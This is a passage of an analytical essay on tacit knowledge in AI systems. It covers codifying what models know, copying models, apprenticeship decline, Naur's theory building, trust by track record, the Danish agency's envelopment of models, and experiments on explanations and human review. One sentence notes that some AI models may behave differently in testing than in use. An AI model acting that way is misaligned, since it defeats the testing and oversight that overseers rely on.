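Some of what a model knows can be written down, but only after work to uncover it. Claude 3.5 Haiku's memorised rule about last digits takes one sentence to state, but researchers had to trace the model's computation to find it. Better tools should reduce this work, particularly if AI systems do the tracing.

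The remaining category is knowledge with no readable form. It's hard to prove that anything belongs in it, because failing to find a readable description doesn't show that none exists. A network's weights also describe it exactly, so "no readable form" has to mean that any description accurate enough for the purpose is too long for a person to take in. For example, a classifier might add up 10,000 faint texture cues, none of which matters much alone. The cues could all be written down, but the list would be too long for anyone to hold in mind.

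The economists' accounting mostly leaves out the effort readers need to understand a description. Cheaper tools don't reduce that effort. A shorter, rougher description might, but whether it is adequate depends on what the reader wants it for. More capable systems can help with the tracing, which could make them easier to describe, but they may also learn more that only a very long description would capture. It isn't clear which effect is larger.

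### When copying replaces teaching

Human tacit knowledge spreads slowly because each learner needs time with someone who has it. Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs point out in *The Human-Machine Knowledge Spiral* (2026) that a trained model doesn't have this limit. (Chatterji is OpenAI's chief economist, though the company didn't support the work.) They study tacit machine knowledge, the abilities that reside in a trained model's parameters and that nobody has put into words. They add five movements of knowledge to Nonaka's four.

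Chatterji and his co-authors use the example of NotCo, a food company founded in 2015, whose AI system Giuseppe proposes plant-based versions of animal foods. The company first gave Giuseppe recipes, chemical measurements and scientific papers, a step they call encoding. One early formula for milk contained dill, and the milk came out green. Giuseppe had plenty of data but still made a mistake that was obvious to anyone in the kitchen.

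Chefs and food scientists then tasted and corrected Giuseppe's proposals, which passed some of their judgement on to the system without anyone having to put it into words (embedding). Giuseppe produced recipes that people could read and test (extraction), including one that combined pineapple and cabbage in the milk NotCo sold in US shops from 2020. Chefs who made enough of these strange recipes began to notice and expect different things (assimilation).

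The fifth movement is machine transfer. NotCo can copy Giuseppe, or adapt it for another company, without anyone first learning what Giuseppe has learned. In 2025 NotCo's AI business announced a partnership with the chocolate maker Barry Callebaut.

Being able to copy a model removes one old reason for writing knowledge down. Companies wrote manuals partly because their experts couldn't be everywhere and would eventually leave. Kimble lists five activities for which Cowan and his co-authors thought codification especially useful: transferring, recombining, describing, memorising and adapting knowledge. Copying a model takes care of transferring and memorising, and further training can do much of the adapting and recombining, but neither produces a description of what the model knows. A copy of Giuseppe is as hard to interpret as the original and has the same faults, so if NotCo had never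 caught the green milk, every licensee would have had to discover the problem itself.

Extraction also doesn't give a readable account of what the system knows. A recipe lists what to mix, but it doesn't explain why to use cabbage or which foods the trick would fail for. That hardly matters to a chef who can taste the result, but it would matter for a product that nobody can test so quickly.

Chatterji and colleagues rely mainly on one company, which they describe largely from patents, press reports and announcements, and they don't measure how much knowledge moves in each direction. But they show that a company can use and sell a skill that nobody there can explain. They think Nonaka's advice still holds, because a model comes without the buyer's context or aims, and people have to supply both.

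### A language model as the expert's interpreter

Language models may also make it much easier to write down what experts know. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) tested this on maths tutoring in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*. In an earlier study, researchers had interviewed four expert tutors about how they respond to a pupil's mistake and condensed the answers into a three-step guide. Cho and her co-authors instead asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to extract the experts' thinking from 320 real tutoring conversations, each with a novice's reply and an expert's reply to the same mistake.

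They then recruited 500 people with no experience of tutoring maths and analysed replies from 456 of them. Each participant saw one of four guides or none, and replied to five mistakes. GPT-4o scored the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness and for caring. The researchers subtracted each novice's average score from an expert's score for the same conversation.

| What the novices received | Gap to the expert, in points |
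|---|---|
| No guide | 0.84 |
| Guide from interviews with experts | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o's guide, written without the conversations | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o's guide from the conversations, limited to three steps | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o's guide from the conversations, any number of steps | −0.09 |

The unrestricted guide from the conversations beat the interview guide by about half a point. It also helped GPT-4o. On 122 unseen conversations, with sounding human added to the scoring, the model's replies rated 0.25 points higher with this guide than with the interview guide, and 0.68 points higher than the experts' own replies.

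The gain over the interview guide came mostly from caring, which scored 0.82 points higher. Usefulness did not differ significantly. The first step in GPT-4o's guide was to acknowledge the pupil's effort, and about 60% of the novices' replies opened with something like "Good try". The interview guide also included encouragement, but only as one of many options.

In another test, GPT-4o scored about the same overall with two sets of general teaching tips from college websites as it did with its own guide, although it scored lower on usefulness. So the experts could probably have stated part of what the model extracted if the interviewers had drawn it out. Cowan and his co-authors would call that knowledge unarticulated rather than inarticulable.

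The scoring is a weakness because GPT-4o marked work shaped by its own guide, though a different model gave similar results. When eight experienced tutors rated a sample, their ranking correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.71 overall but only 0.54 for usefulness.

The model's ability mattered as well. When Cho and colleagues repeated the first steps with Claude 3 Haiku, a weaker model from 2024, none of its guides worked better than having no guide, and one did worse. This suggests that codifying human skill becomes easier as AI improves, at least for skills that leave a written record.

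A guide can improve a novice's replies without describing anything an expert was thinking. The same method might work on machines, with one model using another's decisions to write rules that predict them. People could test those rules on new cases, but they would still not know whether the rules described the computation behind the decisions.

### Fewer apprentices

Two economic models suggest that it still matters whether young people learn by working beside experts, even if machines can copy skills and write guides to them.

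In Ide (2026), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, people live for two periods, first as novices and then as experts. An expert with skill $q$ needs $N$ routine tasks done. Machines can do $I$ of them, and novices do the rest. With machine productivity $m$ and a lower novice productivity $h$, output is

$$q\,m^{I}h^{N-I}.$$

Each working expert therefore takes on $N-I$ novices, and each novice ends up with exactly the mentor's skill. The population contains as many novices as experts, so only the best experts can find novices to hire. If $F$ is the distribution of skill and $a$ is the skill of the weakest expert who still teaches, then

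$$(N-I)\,[1-F(a)]=1.$$

Suppose, for illustration, that each expert needs four novices. The top quarter of experts then teach everybody. If automation reduces that number to two, the top half teach, and half of all novices learn from experts who previously taught nobody. Output rises immediately, because machines do more of the routine work and more experts can produce. But the next generation is less skilled than it would have been without automation, even though every novice still has a job.

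The loss compounds over generations. If skill follows a Pareto distribution with exponent $\theta$ (a distribution with a long tail of very able people), the minimum skill grows by a factor of $(N-I)^{1/\theta}$ each generation. With $\theta=2$, going from four novices to two cuts that factor from 2 to about 1.4.

Novices would pay for a better mentor, but they have no savings and can't borrow against their future skill because a bank can't repossess it. Ide also shows how the result can reverse. If automation reduces supervision enough for the best experts to run more projects, they may teach more novices than before. New kinds of work for juniors also help.

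The model assumes that working together is the only way to pass on tacit knowledge. The tutoring experiment is some evidence against that, though spending a few minutes learning to encourage a child is very different from learning to run a merger.

*The Capability Transfer* (Catrinescu, 2026) models a single firm and assumes that people acquire judgement by practising without help when something is at stake. Juniors can then become experts only on work that the firm's AI doesn't cover, which shrinks as the AI improves. In the baseline, the firm has too few senior staff from 2032, and the loss reaches 1.5% of its work by 2035 and 9% by 2050. These dates shouldn't carry much weight, because they depend on how quickly AI tools absorb tacit knowledge, and Catrinescu has no measured rate for that.

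The evidence so far is mixed. According to US payroll data that Catrinescu cites, by June 2026 employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed ones. The OECD thinks that language models have played a limited part in young people's employment difficulties, and a fall in hiring also doesn't measure skill.

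A study of four Polish endoscopy centres found that after AI assistance became routine, doctors working without it found adenomas, growths that can turn cancerous, in 22.4% of examinations, down from 28.4% before. Because the study compared two different periods, other changes may have contributed to the drop.

If these worries are right, people will have fewer experts to learn from and will depend more on written explanations. But if Polanyi is right that a text needs a skilled reader, fewer people will be able to use those explanations.

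### Asking for reasons that aren't there

People can also demand reasons for a judgement when nobody can put those reasons into words. One argument against demanding them uses the example of AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo combined a tree search, which plays out possible sequences of moves, with a neural network that rates how promising a position is. Anyone can read the sequences, but the rating depends on an enormous number of earlier games, and nobody can trace it back to particular ones.

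Suppose a Go player asks why AlphaGo made a certain move. Its engineers could have it look for a few continuations that turn out as the network predicted, and show him those. He might well find them convincing, but he would understand only superficially why the program chose the move.

On this view, people do something similar when one mental process reaches a conclusion and another finds presentable arguments for it. An organisation that insists on arguments will get more of them, including invented ones. A chess grandmaster allowed to play only moves he can justify will play worse. If a colleague refutes an invented argument, the person who gave it may abandon a sound judgement that never depended on it.

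A trainer may doubt that a new time-management system will help a particular client. If someone presses her for reasons, she may mention a study she half remembers, hear that it is weak, and drop her objection. She would do better to admit that she can't explain the feeling, but that it comes from watching about a hundred people on her courses, and that such feelings have been right more often than not. The remedy is to describe what the judgement was trained on and how it has performed.

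The AlphaGo story is a thought experiment. The shock experiment shows that the reason a person gives for a correct judgement may not be the real one, but it doesn't show that asking for reasons makes decisions worse.

The remedy also needs feedback. A Go player finds out who won, but a recruiter who trusts her feel for people may never learn how the candidates she rejected did elsewhere. For an AI system, the equivalent would be a description of its training data and past errors. People can write down this useful information even when they can't write down the system's skill.

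### A software firm whose agents write the code

A firm that sells billing software to hospitals might have AI agents write most of its code. Staff would describe what they want, the agents would write and test the code, and a developer would approve the result. Because every step of the program exists as text, this should be an easy case for codification.

The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur gave a reason to doubt that in his 1985 essay *Programming as Theory Building*. He argued that programmers mainly produce a "theory" in their own heads, and that the code and documents are by-products. Someone who has the theory can explain how each part of the program relates to the world outside it, say why it is built that way, and see how best to change it to meet new demands.

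Naur described a group that had written a compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions. A second group took it over to extend it, with full documentation and the first group's advice. Several of the second group's proposals added patches instead of using what the existing design could already do. The first group saw this at once and found simple solutions within the design. Years later, other programmers had buried that design under additions. Naur concluded that a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up, even if it keeps running, and that documents alone can't revive it.

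The billing firm might order its developers to double their output with AI, and they might do so with no rise in the share of code changes that the firm later reverses. That would be evidence against the simplest fear, that much of the extra code would be bad enough to need removing.

Counting reversed changes wouldn't test Naur's claim, because a team reverses a change when someone notices it has done harm, and patches like the ones he described can work well. The damage comes later, when each patch makes the next change harder. To find it, the firm would have to track over several years how much work a typical change takes, or ask its developers to predict what a change will break.

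Suppose the billing software has an odd rounding rule because one insurer rejects any claim that is off by a cent. A hospital asks for a new way to split bills between insurers. A developer who holds the theory knows about the rule and sees the problem immediately. If nobody holds the theory, the firm can still order the change and run its tests, but its staff can't tell whether the change fits the design, or whether a series of such requests means that the product needs rebuilding.

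They also can't teach new colleagues. Naur thought newcomers had to work closely with people who already had the theory. Ide cites a study of a Fortune 500 firm in which younger engineers who sat near experienced colleagues got more feedback and later wrote better code.

An AI that answers questions about the code could replace much of this. It can find every place that uses the rounding rule and every message that mentions it. Under Naur's practical standard, a person has the theory of a program if they can explain, justify and modify the program well. An agent that met this standard would have the theory in the sense that matters for maintenance, and the firm could copy the agent and would never lose it to retirement. Naur was thinking of people reading documents, and such an agent reads them very differently.

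But the agent can only work from what somebody recorded. If the insurer complained by phone, the agent will find the rule but not the reason for it, and may well make up a plausible one. Catrinescu lists a regulator's habits and the reasons for a 2019 decision as examples of knowledge that no AI vendor can supply.

Li and Zhao (2026) similarly argue in *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI* that written procedures usually give the rule and leave out the cases where it failed. One of their examples is a policy that staff should empathise with upset customers before discussing a solution. It leaves out the customer who got angrier when staff empathised, because he wanted to know how much his refund would be.

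The firm can close part of this gap with little effort by having its agents record the reason for each change when they make it, along with the options they rejected. Those records would be better than explanations invented years later, though someone would still have to check that the stated reasons were the real ones.

Even good answers only help someone who knows what to ask. An employee with no theory of the billing system wouldn't think to ask about rounding, and wouldn't notice if the answer was wrong. So the firm needs a few people who know what the software is for, which of its rules come from insurers and regulators, and where a mistake would be expensive, even if they don't know every line. The firm could test whether they know enough by asking them to predict what a proposed change will affect before they consult the agent.

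## Trusting a system by its record instead of its reasons

Perhaps nobody needs to put a system's knowledge into words if people can check its results. Heart patients often check their own pulse after getting a pacemaker and gradually stop, though few ever learn how the device works. Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, uses this example to argue that interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient for trusting an AI system, and that people instead need to be able to run the system as often as they like and see what it does.

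The argument for trusting a system by its record is strong, because someone deciding whether to rely on a system mainly wants to know how it will behave. If testers have plenty of independent samples of the cases it will meet, and agree on what counts as success, they can measure its success rate directly, and an explanation of how it works would not change that measurement. They can also rerun a program on the same input, and what they learn applies to every copy, whereas a surgeon's record applies only to that surgeon. The argument seems to get stronger as systems improve, because their records get better.

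Shen accepts that testers often lack such samples or can't say exactly what would count as success. They then have to use other evidence to infer how the system will behave. Interpretability can help, because it may need much less data and can work when nobody has fully specified the goal. Much of the dispute is therefore about how often testers face these problems.

### Medicine's unexplained treatments

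The philosopher Alex John London makes the case for medicine. His argument runs roughly as follows.

1. People expect experts to explain their decisions because they have fields like structural engineering in mind, where engineers know the causes well enough to predict how a bridge will bear a load.
2. Doctors don't know the causes of disease and recovery that well. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and it is still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood.
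3. Where people understand causes poorly, careful testing is a better guide than explanation.
4. Researchers can test an opaque AI system much as they test a treatment.
5. Preferring a less accurate system because it is easier to explain leads to missed diagnoses and needless tests.

London concludes that doctors should ask for proof that a system is accurate at a specific task, and that a blanket demand for explanations would harm patients.

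London's best evidence that explanations can mislead is radical mastectomy. Surgeons long preferred it on the theory that removing more tissue made breast cancer less likely to return, until trials showed the theory was false. He also defends the pneumonia model that rated patients with asthma as safer than others, on the grounds that it was right about their risk under standard care. He wants regulators to limit each system to the uses researchers have tested it for, and hospitals to keep checking its accuracy afterwards.

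The comparison with drugs is weak because aspirin is the same compound in every hospital, while a model's accuracy can depend on the scanner and on how staff take the pictures. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote thinks opacity is a problem when it makes it harder to ensure that a model works in new settings, or harder for clinicians and machines to make good decisions together. A model that is accurate in tests also doesn't necessarily benefit patients, since a doctor still has to decide how much weight to give its result. The history of mastectomy is a warning against untested explanations, but it doesn't show how useful a tested one would be.

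A review of this debate, *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations. London's argument is most convincing when a doctor uses the system for one well-tested task.

### Reliable processes

In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) offer a more general theory, computational reliabilism, which holds that people are justified in believing a system's results if a reliable process produced them. They start from the claim that nobody can follow every step of a complex algorithm. A tool that explains the algorithm is itself an algorithm, so if the user can't vouch for the tool, the opacity has only moved from the original algorithm to the tool.

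The grounds for trust must then come from outside the algorithm, and Durán and Jongsma take four of them from earlier work on computer simulations. Developers can compare the system's results with known solutions and experimental data. They can test whether a result depends on some quirk of the model. They can also look at how well similar methods have worked and ask experts to judge the system. If these checks support the system, a doctor can be justified in believing that a recommended dose of chemotherapy is right without knowing how the software calculated it.

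If a black box can earn trust through its record, so can a tool that explains it, which undercuts Durán and Jongsma's objection to explanation tools. For example, researchers swapped Claude's Texas features for California ones to test whether an explanation correctly predicted the result. Durán and Jongsma also include transparency in their list of grounds for trust, and at one point they call it necessary, which seems to contradict their claim that trust doesn't require it.

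A system's record in one place also doesn't always predict how well it will work in another. Durán and Jongsma note that IBM's cancer adviser, Watson for Oncology, was not equally reliable at the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York and at the Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen.

They also think that being justified in believing a prediction isn't enough to justify acting on it. Suppose a reliable algorithm predicts that a premature baby is at higher risk of sepsis. One doctor gives antibiotics immediately, while another waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both accept the prediction and both are putting safety first. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) discuss this gap between belief and action and still see reasons to fear such algorithms.

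Although an explanation of the algorithm wouldn't settle how to weigh infection against side effects, a doctor who learned that the alert came from a loose sensor would have a good reason to wait. The record shows how often such alerts are right, but she may need the explanation to recognise that this one is wrong.

### Interpretability as a means

Maya Krishnan questions whether opacity is a problem in its own right. *Against Interpretability* (2020) argues that people want interpretable systems mostly to achieve other goals, such as fairness, and that other methods may achieve those goals. For example, a bank worried about discrimination can compare its model's decisions for similar men and women without looking inside the model.

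Krishnan also thinks the demand for interpretability is often confused, because a causal account of how a network works doesn't justify its output. Pedeferri's (2021) summary, also titled *Against Interpretability*, quotes her comparison with someone who is asked for their reasons and describes "how their neurons are firing".

She concedes that this isn't a decisive case for abandoning the concept. Whether another method will do depends on the purpose. Comparing outcomes reveals only the kinds of discrimination that somebody thought to test for, so the bank might never notice that its model penalises people who live near a particular hospital. An engineer needs a causal account to repair a fault, even though that account may not justify a decision. Scientists who hope to learn from a model want the explanation itself.

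### Is there a double standard?

People rarely demand to know how someone else's brain reached a decision. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, suspect that critics hold AI to a standard that no human meets. A loan officer may decide largely on a first impression, then give respectable reasons and sincerely believe them. Even good reasons describe what someone believed and wanted, and leave out the workings of their brain. Zerilli and his co-authors support a right to explanation, but think that explanations of AI decisions should usually be of this everyday kind.

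Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, reduces the argument to two premises:

1. Opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers.
2. If so, it is a mistake to ask for more transparency from AI.

Hill rejects the second premise. He thinks the hidden processes behind human decisions are stable, similar from person to person, and safe, whereas AI systems change quickly and differ in their data and goals. A prejudiced loan officer discriminates in predictable ways, but an AI system might discriminate in new ways that are better hidden.

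It would be fairer to say that human failings are familiar, and that institutions have built second opinions and appeals around them, than to call humans "safe". Hill admits that the difference might disappear if there were only one kind of opaque AI, it changed slowly, and people had observed it for a long time. His reply therefore depends on AI systems having short records that soon go out of date. This is true of today's leading models, which developers replace within months, but may not be true of a hospital device that stays the same for 20 years.

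### How a Danish agency fenced in its models

An organisation can also make an opaque system safe to use by restricting its inputs, outputs, data and tasks instead of explaining it. This is called envelopment. The term comes from factory robotics, where a robot's work envelope is the space its arm can reach, often marked by stripes on the floor. If people stay out of that space, the robot doesn't need to recognise them.

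*Sociotechnical Envelopment of Artificial Intelligence* (Asatiani, Malo and colleagues, 2021) uses eight projects to examine how the Danish Business Authority did something similar with software. The agency has about 700 employees and keeps a register of roughly 809,000 companies.

| Project | What the model was for | Type of model |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | Estimating whether a document that sets up a company is signed | Neural network |
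| Sector Code | Checking a company's industry code against its description of its activities | Neural network |
| Company Registration | Estimating the probability of fraud by new companies | Gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees |
| Bankruptcy | Estimating the probability that a company will fail | Gradient boosting |
| Auditor's Statement | Estimating the probability of violations in how a company values its assets | Random forest |
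| Land and Buildings | Estimating the probability of breaches of accounting policy on property | Random forest |
| ID Verification | Reading the machine-readable text on identity documents | Existing software called PassportEye |
| Recommendation | Suggesting content on the agency's website | Not yet decided |

The agency added some of the limits after failures. When an outside evaluator gave the signature model a picture of a wooden toy animal, the model classed it as a signed document. The agency then added a filter to reject anything that wasn't a picture of a paper document. It also gave each model a narrow task and connected the models loosely, so that one model's errors would be less likely to spread. The models didn't learn while in use. Instead, staff retrained them in stages on data they had selected.

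This left people with plenty of work. Case workers, the officials who deal with individual companies, helped evaluate the models and decide when to retrain them. They could adjust the confidence threshold at which some models flagged a case. They could also "mute" a model. They muted one whose output they found useless, and the data scientists took it down to retrain it. For models that affected the public, a case worker checked every suggested decision.

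The signature model, for example, can work without explanations because the case worker can check the document herself. If a company asks why the agency rejected its document, she can say that she looked at it and found no signature. That reason justifies the decision in a way that a list of the network's weights couldn't.

Fraud is harder, because nobody can tell at a glance whether a new company is honest and because fraud changes over time. One case worker recalled that many bakeries had once committed fraud, and that other departments still wanted models to find cases exactly like earlier ones. By then the fraudsters had moved on to flowers and computers, so a model with an excellent record on bakeries would have been checking the wrong businesses.

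The study covers one public agency and relies heavily on what its staff said, and the researchers couldn't examine long-term effects. The agency also partly funded one of the researchers, a doctoral student. The study is still good evidence that an organisation can use opaque models responsibly. But envelopment only changed what staff needed to understand, and they still had to know the task, the data and the limits of each model. Asatiani and colleagues also advise organisations to look hard for a readable model before using an opaque one.

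### When the system is general

Asatiani and colleagues explain envelopment with a principle from cybernetics, the study of control systems: a system must be able to handle at least as much variety as its surroundings present. An envelope reduces that variety, while greater capability lets the system handle more of it. A more capable system should therefore be safe in a larger envelope, but someone has to find out how much larger.

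That is difficult for a general-purpose agent. A toy animal is clearly not a document, but it may take an expert to tell whether an unusual tax question is beyond the agent's competence. Developers train such systems on far more text than people could check by hand. An agent that can write and run code can produce a huge range of outputs, and reviewing a long program may take nearly as long as writing it.

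A company can still limit the damage from an agent without having to predict what the agent will do. It can give the agent read-only access to company records, cap its spending or require a person to approve every payment. It can also give a general model a narrow job, such as sorting invoices, and build up a record for that job alone.

But tight limits make a general agent much less useful. A company that wants an agent to negotiate with suppliers or run a project must let it handle situations that nobody listed in advance, and the agent's record on invoices is weak evidence of how it will behave in them.

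### What a clean record can prove

Suppose a system has the same probability $p$ of failing in each independent trial. The chance that it gets through $n$ trials without failing is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of $p$ that would make such a clean run only 5% likely:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

A thousand trials without a failure support the claim that the system fails less than about three times in a thousand. Showing that it fails less than once in a million takes about three million trials without a failure. If it fails once during the test, the number of trials needed rises to about 4.7 million.

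Even a rate of one in a million may not be low enough. Over a billion uses, it means 1,000 expected failures, which would be a disaster if they were wrong doses of chemotherapy, though they would hardly matter if they were misfiled letters. The true rate could be much lower, but testers can't establish that from three million clean trials. They would need about three billion to get the upper bound down to one expected failure in a billion uses.

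The trials must also match the conditions of use. If a medical model fails only on images from a new type of scanner, no number of tests on images from the old ones will reveal it. Near-identical test questions provide much less evidence than independent ones. A low average failure rate also offers little protection against an attacker, who can search for the inputs that cause failures. The calculation also assumes that the system behaves the same way in testing as in use, which is in serious doubt for some AI models.

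Strictly, a system's record starts again whenever developers change the system. They can carry over the old record only if they have reason to think the change did not affect the relevant behaviour, and an explanation of how the system works could provide that reason.

### Driverless cars and hurricanes

Driverless cars have an unusually long record in open settings. Waymo's robotaxis have had far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers on comparable roads. Injury crashes are common enough to make this strong evidence, and nobody had to read the cars' software to collect it.

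Deaths are much rarer. If a fleet drove 300 million miles without a death, the upper bound on its death rate would be about one per 100 million miles, which is close to the overall rate on American roads. That record alone would barely show that the cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers.

Crash figures also leave out some failures. If several driverless cars drove into a construction closure on a freeway without injuring anyone, the injury figures wouldn't change. A regulator could respond by barring the cars from freeways without knowing why they drove into the closure.

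Deciding when to let the cars back on the freeway is harder. A few months of freeway driving without incident might include very few closures, so it would help to know why the cars drove into closures and whether a repair fixes that cause or only handles the closures they have already encountered.

Hurricane forecasts are easier to judge. Google DeepMind's AI model was among the most accurate at predicting storms' paths in the 2025 Atlantic season.

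Forecasters can compare each prediction with what the storm did a few days later, and they can check the model against others in the meantime. They still issue the official forecast. The record contains fewer independent tests than the number of forecasts suggests, because a season has only so many storms and successive forecasts for the same storm tend to share errors. A model that is accurate on average may also be wrong about a storm unlike any in its training data. Models built on the physics of the atmosphere are useful for such storms because they are likely to fail in different ways.

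### Where a record is enough

A record can replace reasons when a task is frequent, people can score the results quickly, conditions are stable and mistakes are recoverable. Checking signatures nearly meets these conditions. The agency gets many documents, a person can see whether the model was right, signatures change little, and a company can complain if the agency wrongly rejects its form. For such a task, better performance reduces the need for an explanation, at least when deciding whether to rely on the system, though people affected by a decision may still be owed reasons.

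Other tasks make a system's record hard to rely on for different reasons. A recruiter rarely learns how rejected candidates would have done, so a hiring model may make thousands of decisions without building up a useful record. Fraud changes as fraudsters adapt, so a fraud model's record can go out of date. City driving is frequent and crashes can be counted, but deaths are irreversible, so the acceptable failure rate is very low and the record needed to prove it is very long. Backups, human checks and the power to stop a system can partly compensate, because they make mistakes easier to catch or reverse.

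As AI systems become more capable, their records on familiar tasks will grow, and people will have less reason to ask how the systems do those tasks. But people will also give them longer and less familiar tasks, such as planning a power grid or running a ten-year research programme. For these, there will be few earlier attempts to judge the systems by, and it may take years to find out whether any of those attempts succeeded.

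## Whether explanations help people catch an AI's mistakes

A system with a good record still makes mistakes, so many organisations have a person check each output, as the Danish case workers did for decisions that affected the public. Regulators hope explanations will improve these checks. The US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to make the logic of medical AI as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

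Reviewers can make two kinds of mistakes: accepting a wrong output (overreliance) and rejecting a right one (underreliance). An explanation that only makes people more likely to agree with the AI will reduce underreliance but increase overreliance. Whether this helps overall depends on how often the AI is right.

### What a reviewer has to achieve

Let the AI be right with probability $a$. A reviewer corrects a share $d$ of its wrong outputs and spoils a share $f$ of its right ones. The two together are right in $a(1-f)+(1-a)d$ of cases, while the AI alone is right in $a$, so the reviewer adds

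$$(1-a)d-af.$$

This is positive only if $d/f$ exceeds $a/(1-a)$. As the AI improves, there are fewer wrong outputs to correct and more right ones to spoil, so the reviewer has to be much better at telling them apart. The last two columns below are for a reviewer who corrects half of the AI's mistakes.

| Accuracy of the AI | Ratio $d/f$ needed | Share of right outputs the reviewer can spoil before doing net harm | Outputs reviewed per mistake corrected |
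|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 12.5% | 10 |
| 95% | 19 | 2.6% | 40 |
| 99% | 99 | 0.5% | 200 |

At 99% accuracy, 200 outputs contain two mistakes. The reviewer corrects one of them, but making just one of the 198 correct outputs wrong would cancel the benefit.

An explanation can help by raising $d$ or lowering $f$, but one that only persuades lowers both. For an AI that is right 99% of the time, lowering $f$ by one percentage point offsets lowering $d$ by 99, so a persuasive explanation can improve the joint score while making the reviewer nearly useless as a check. The joint score then only approaches the AI's score alone. To beat the AI's score, the reviewer needs an explanation that looks different when the AI is wrong.

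### Apartments with too many bathrooms

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) describes four experiments run at Microsoft Research with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. They all saw the same apartments and predictions, but some had a model with two inputs (bathrooms and floor area) and others had one with eight. Only some participants could see how much each input added to the price.

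In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who could see inside the two-input model were the best at guessing what it would predict. They were a quarter of a point more confident in it, on a five-point scale, than people with the eight-input black box. But they did not follow its predictions any more closely, even though they would have done better on ordinary apartments, on average, by accepting them.

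The researchers also invented an apartment that the model would price far too high. It had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model added $350,000 for every bathroom, however few bedrooms there were. People who could see the $350,000 figure corrected this prediction less than people who couldn't. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices closer to the US average, gave the same result.

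This probably happened because the extra numbers distracted people from the odd apartment. In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and those with a transparent model then corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, some participants saw a note pointing out the unusual apartments, and the disadvantage of transparency almost disappeared. The result shows that people can understand a model better without getting better at catching its mistakes. It doesn't show that transparency usually does harm, because the participants were laypeople earning a small flat fee and the result depends on one or two strange apartments.

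### Clinicians and a biased model

Medical training didn't solve the problem. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including laboratory results and chest X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. They were right 73.0% of the time without AI. They then saw predictions from a standard model and from models the researchers had deliberately biased. About half also got heatmaps showing which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model.

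| What the clinicians saw | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 |
| Standard model with heatmaps | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 |
| Biased model with heatmaps | −9.1 |

One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. Its heatmaps highlighted signs of age well outside the lungs, such as low bone density, but some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who didn't have it. Kaur and colleagues had imagined a similar case, in which a radiologist sees evidence of a shortcut and explains it away.

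The heatmaps highlighted the real problem, but a clinician had to realise that bright bones meant the model was responding to age. Jabbour told the University of Michigan that clinicians have to understand both an explanation and what it is communicating. The heatmaps recovered about 2.3 points of the lost accuracy (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), so they may have helped modestly, but they clearly didn't restore all of it.

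A smaller experiment had a similar result with a model that wasn't biased. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes 35 neurosurgeons who each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the AI's prediction, and to 88.5% when they also saw a map of the influential pixels, but the extra gain wasn't statistically significant. In another study in the review, with 118 participants, explanations showing how an image would have to change to get a different result did best on understanding, trust and satisfaction. That study's ratings don't measure how many mistakes people catch, and the apartment experiments are a reason not to assume that explanations with higher ratings help people catch more.

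### A hundred experiments together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone (Hedges' $g$), but 0.23 worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. Adding explanations made no significant difference, and neither did showing how confident the AI was.

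Whether the person or the AI performed better alone mattered much more. When the person was better, the two together did better than either alone ($g=0.46$). When the AI was better, the two together did worse than the AI alone ($g=-0.54$).

One set of experiments used the same design for three tasks, including identifying birds and spotting fake hotel reviews, with an AI that was right 73% of the time in each. People identified 81% of birds correctly alone and 90% with the AI. The AI made 27 mistakes per 100 birds, so people must have corrected at least 17 of them to reach 90%. On fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, four points below the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse at a task are also worse at judging when to trust the AI, which would mean that $d/f$ tends to be lowest where the AI is strongest.

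The averages combine studies whose results varied widely, and laboratory tasks may not resemble real work. The null result for explanations also combines many kinds of explanation, most of which listed or highlighted the features that influenced a model. Language models can give reasons in fluent prose and answer questions about them, so newer experiments might have produced different results.

### Fluent reasons from language models

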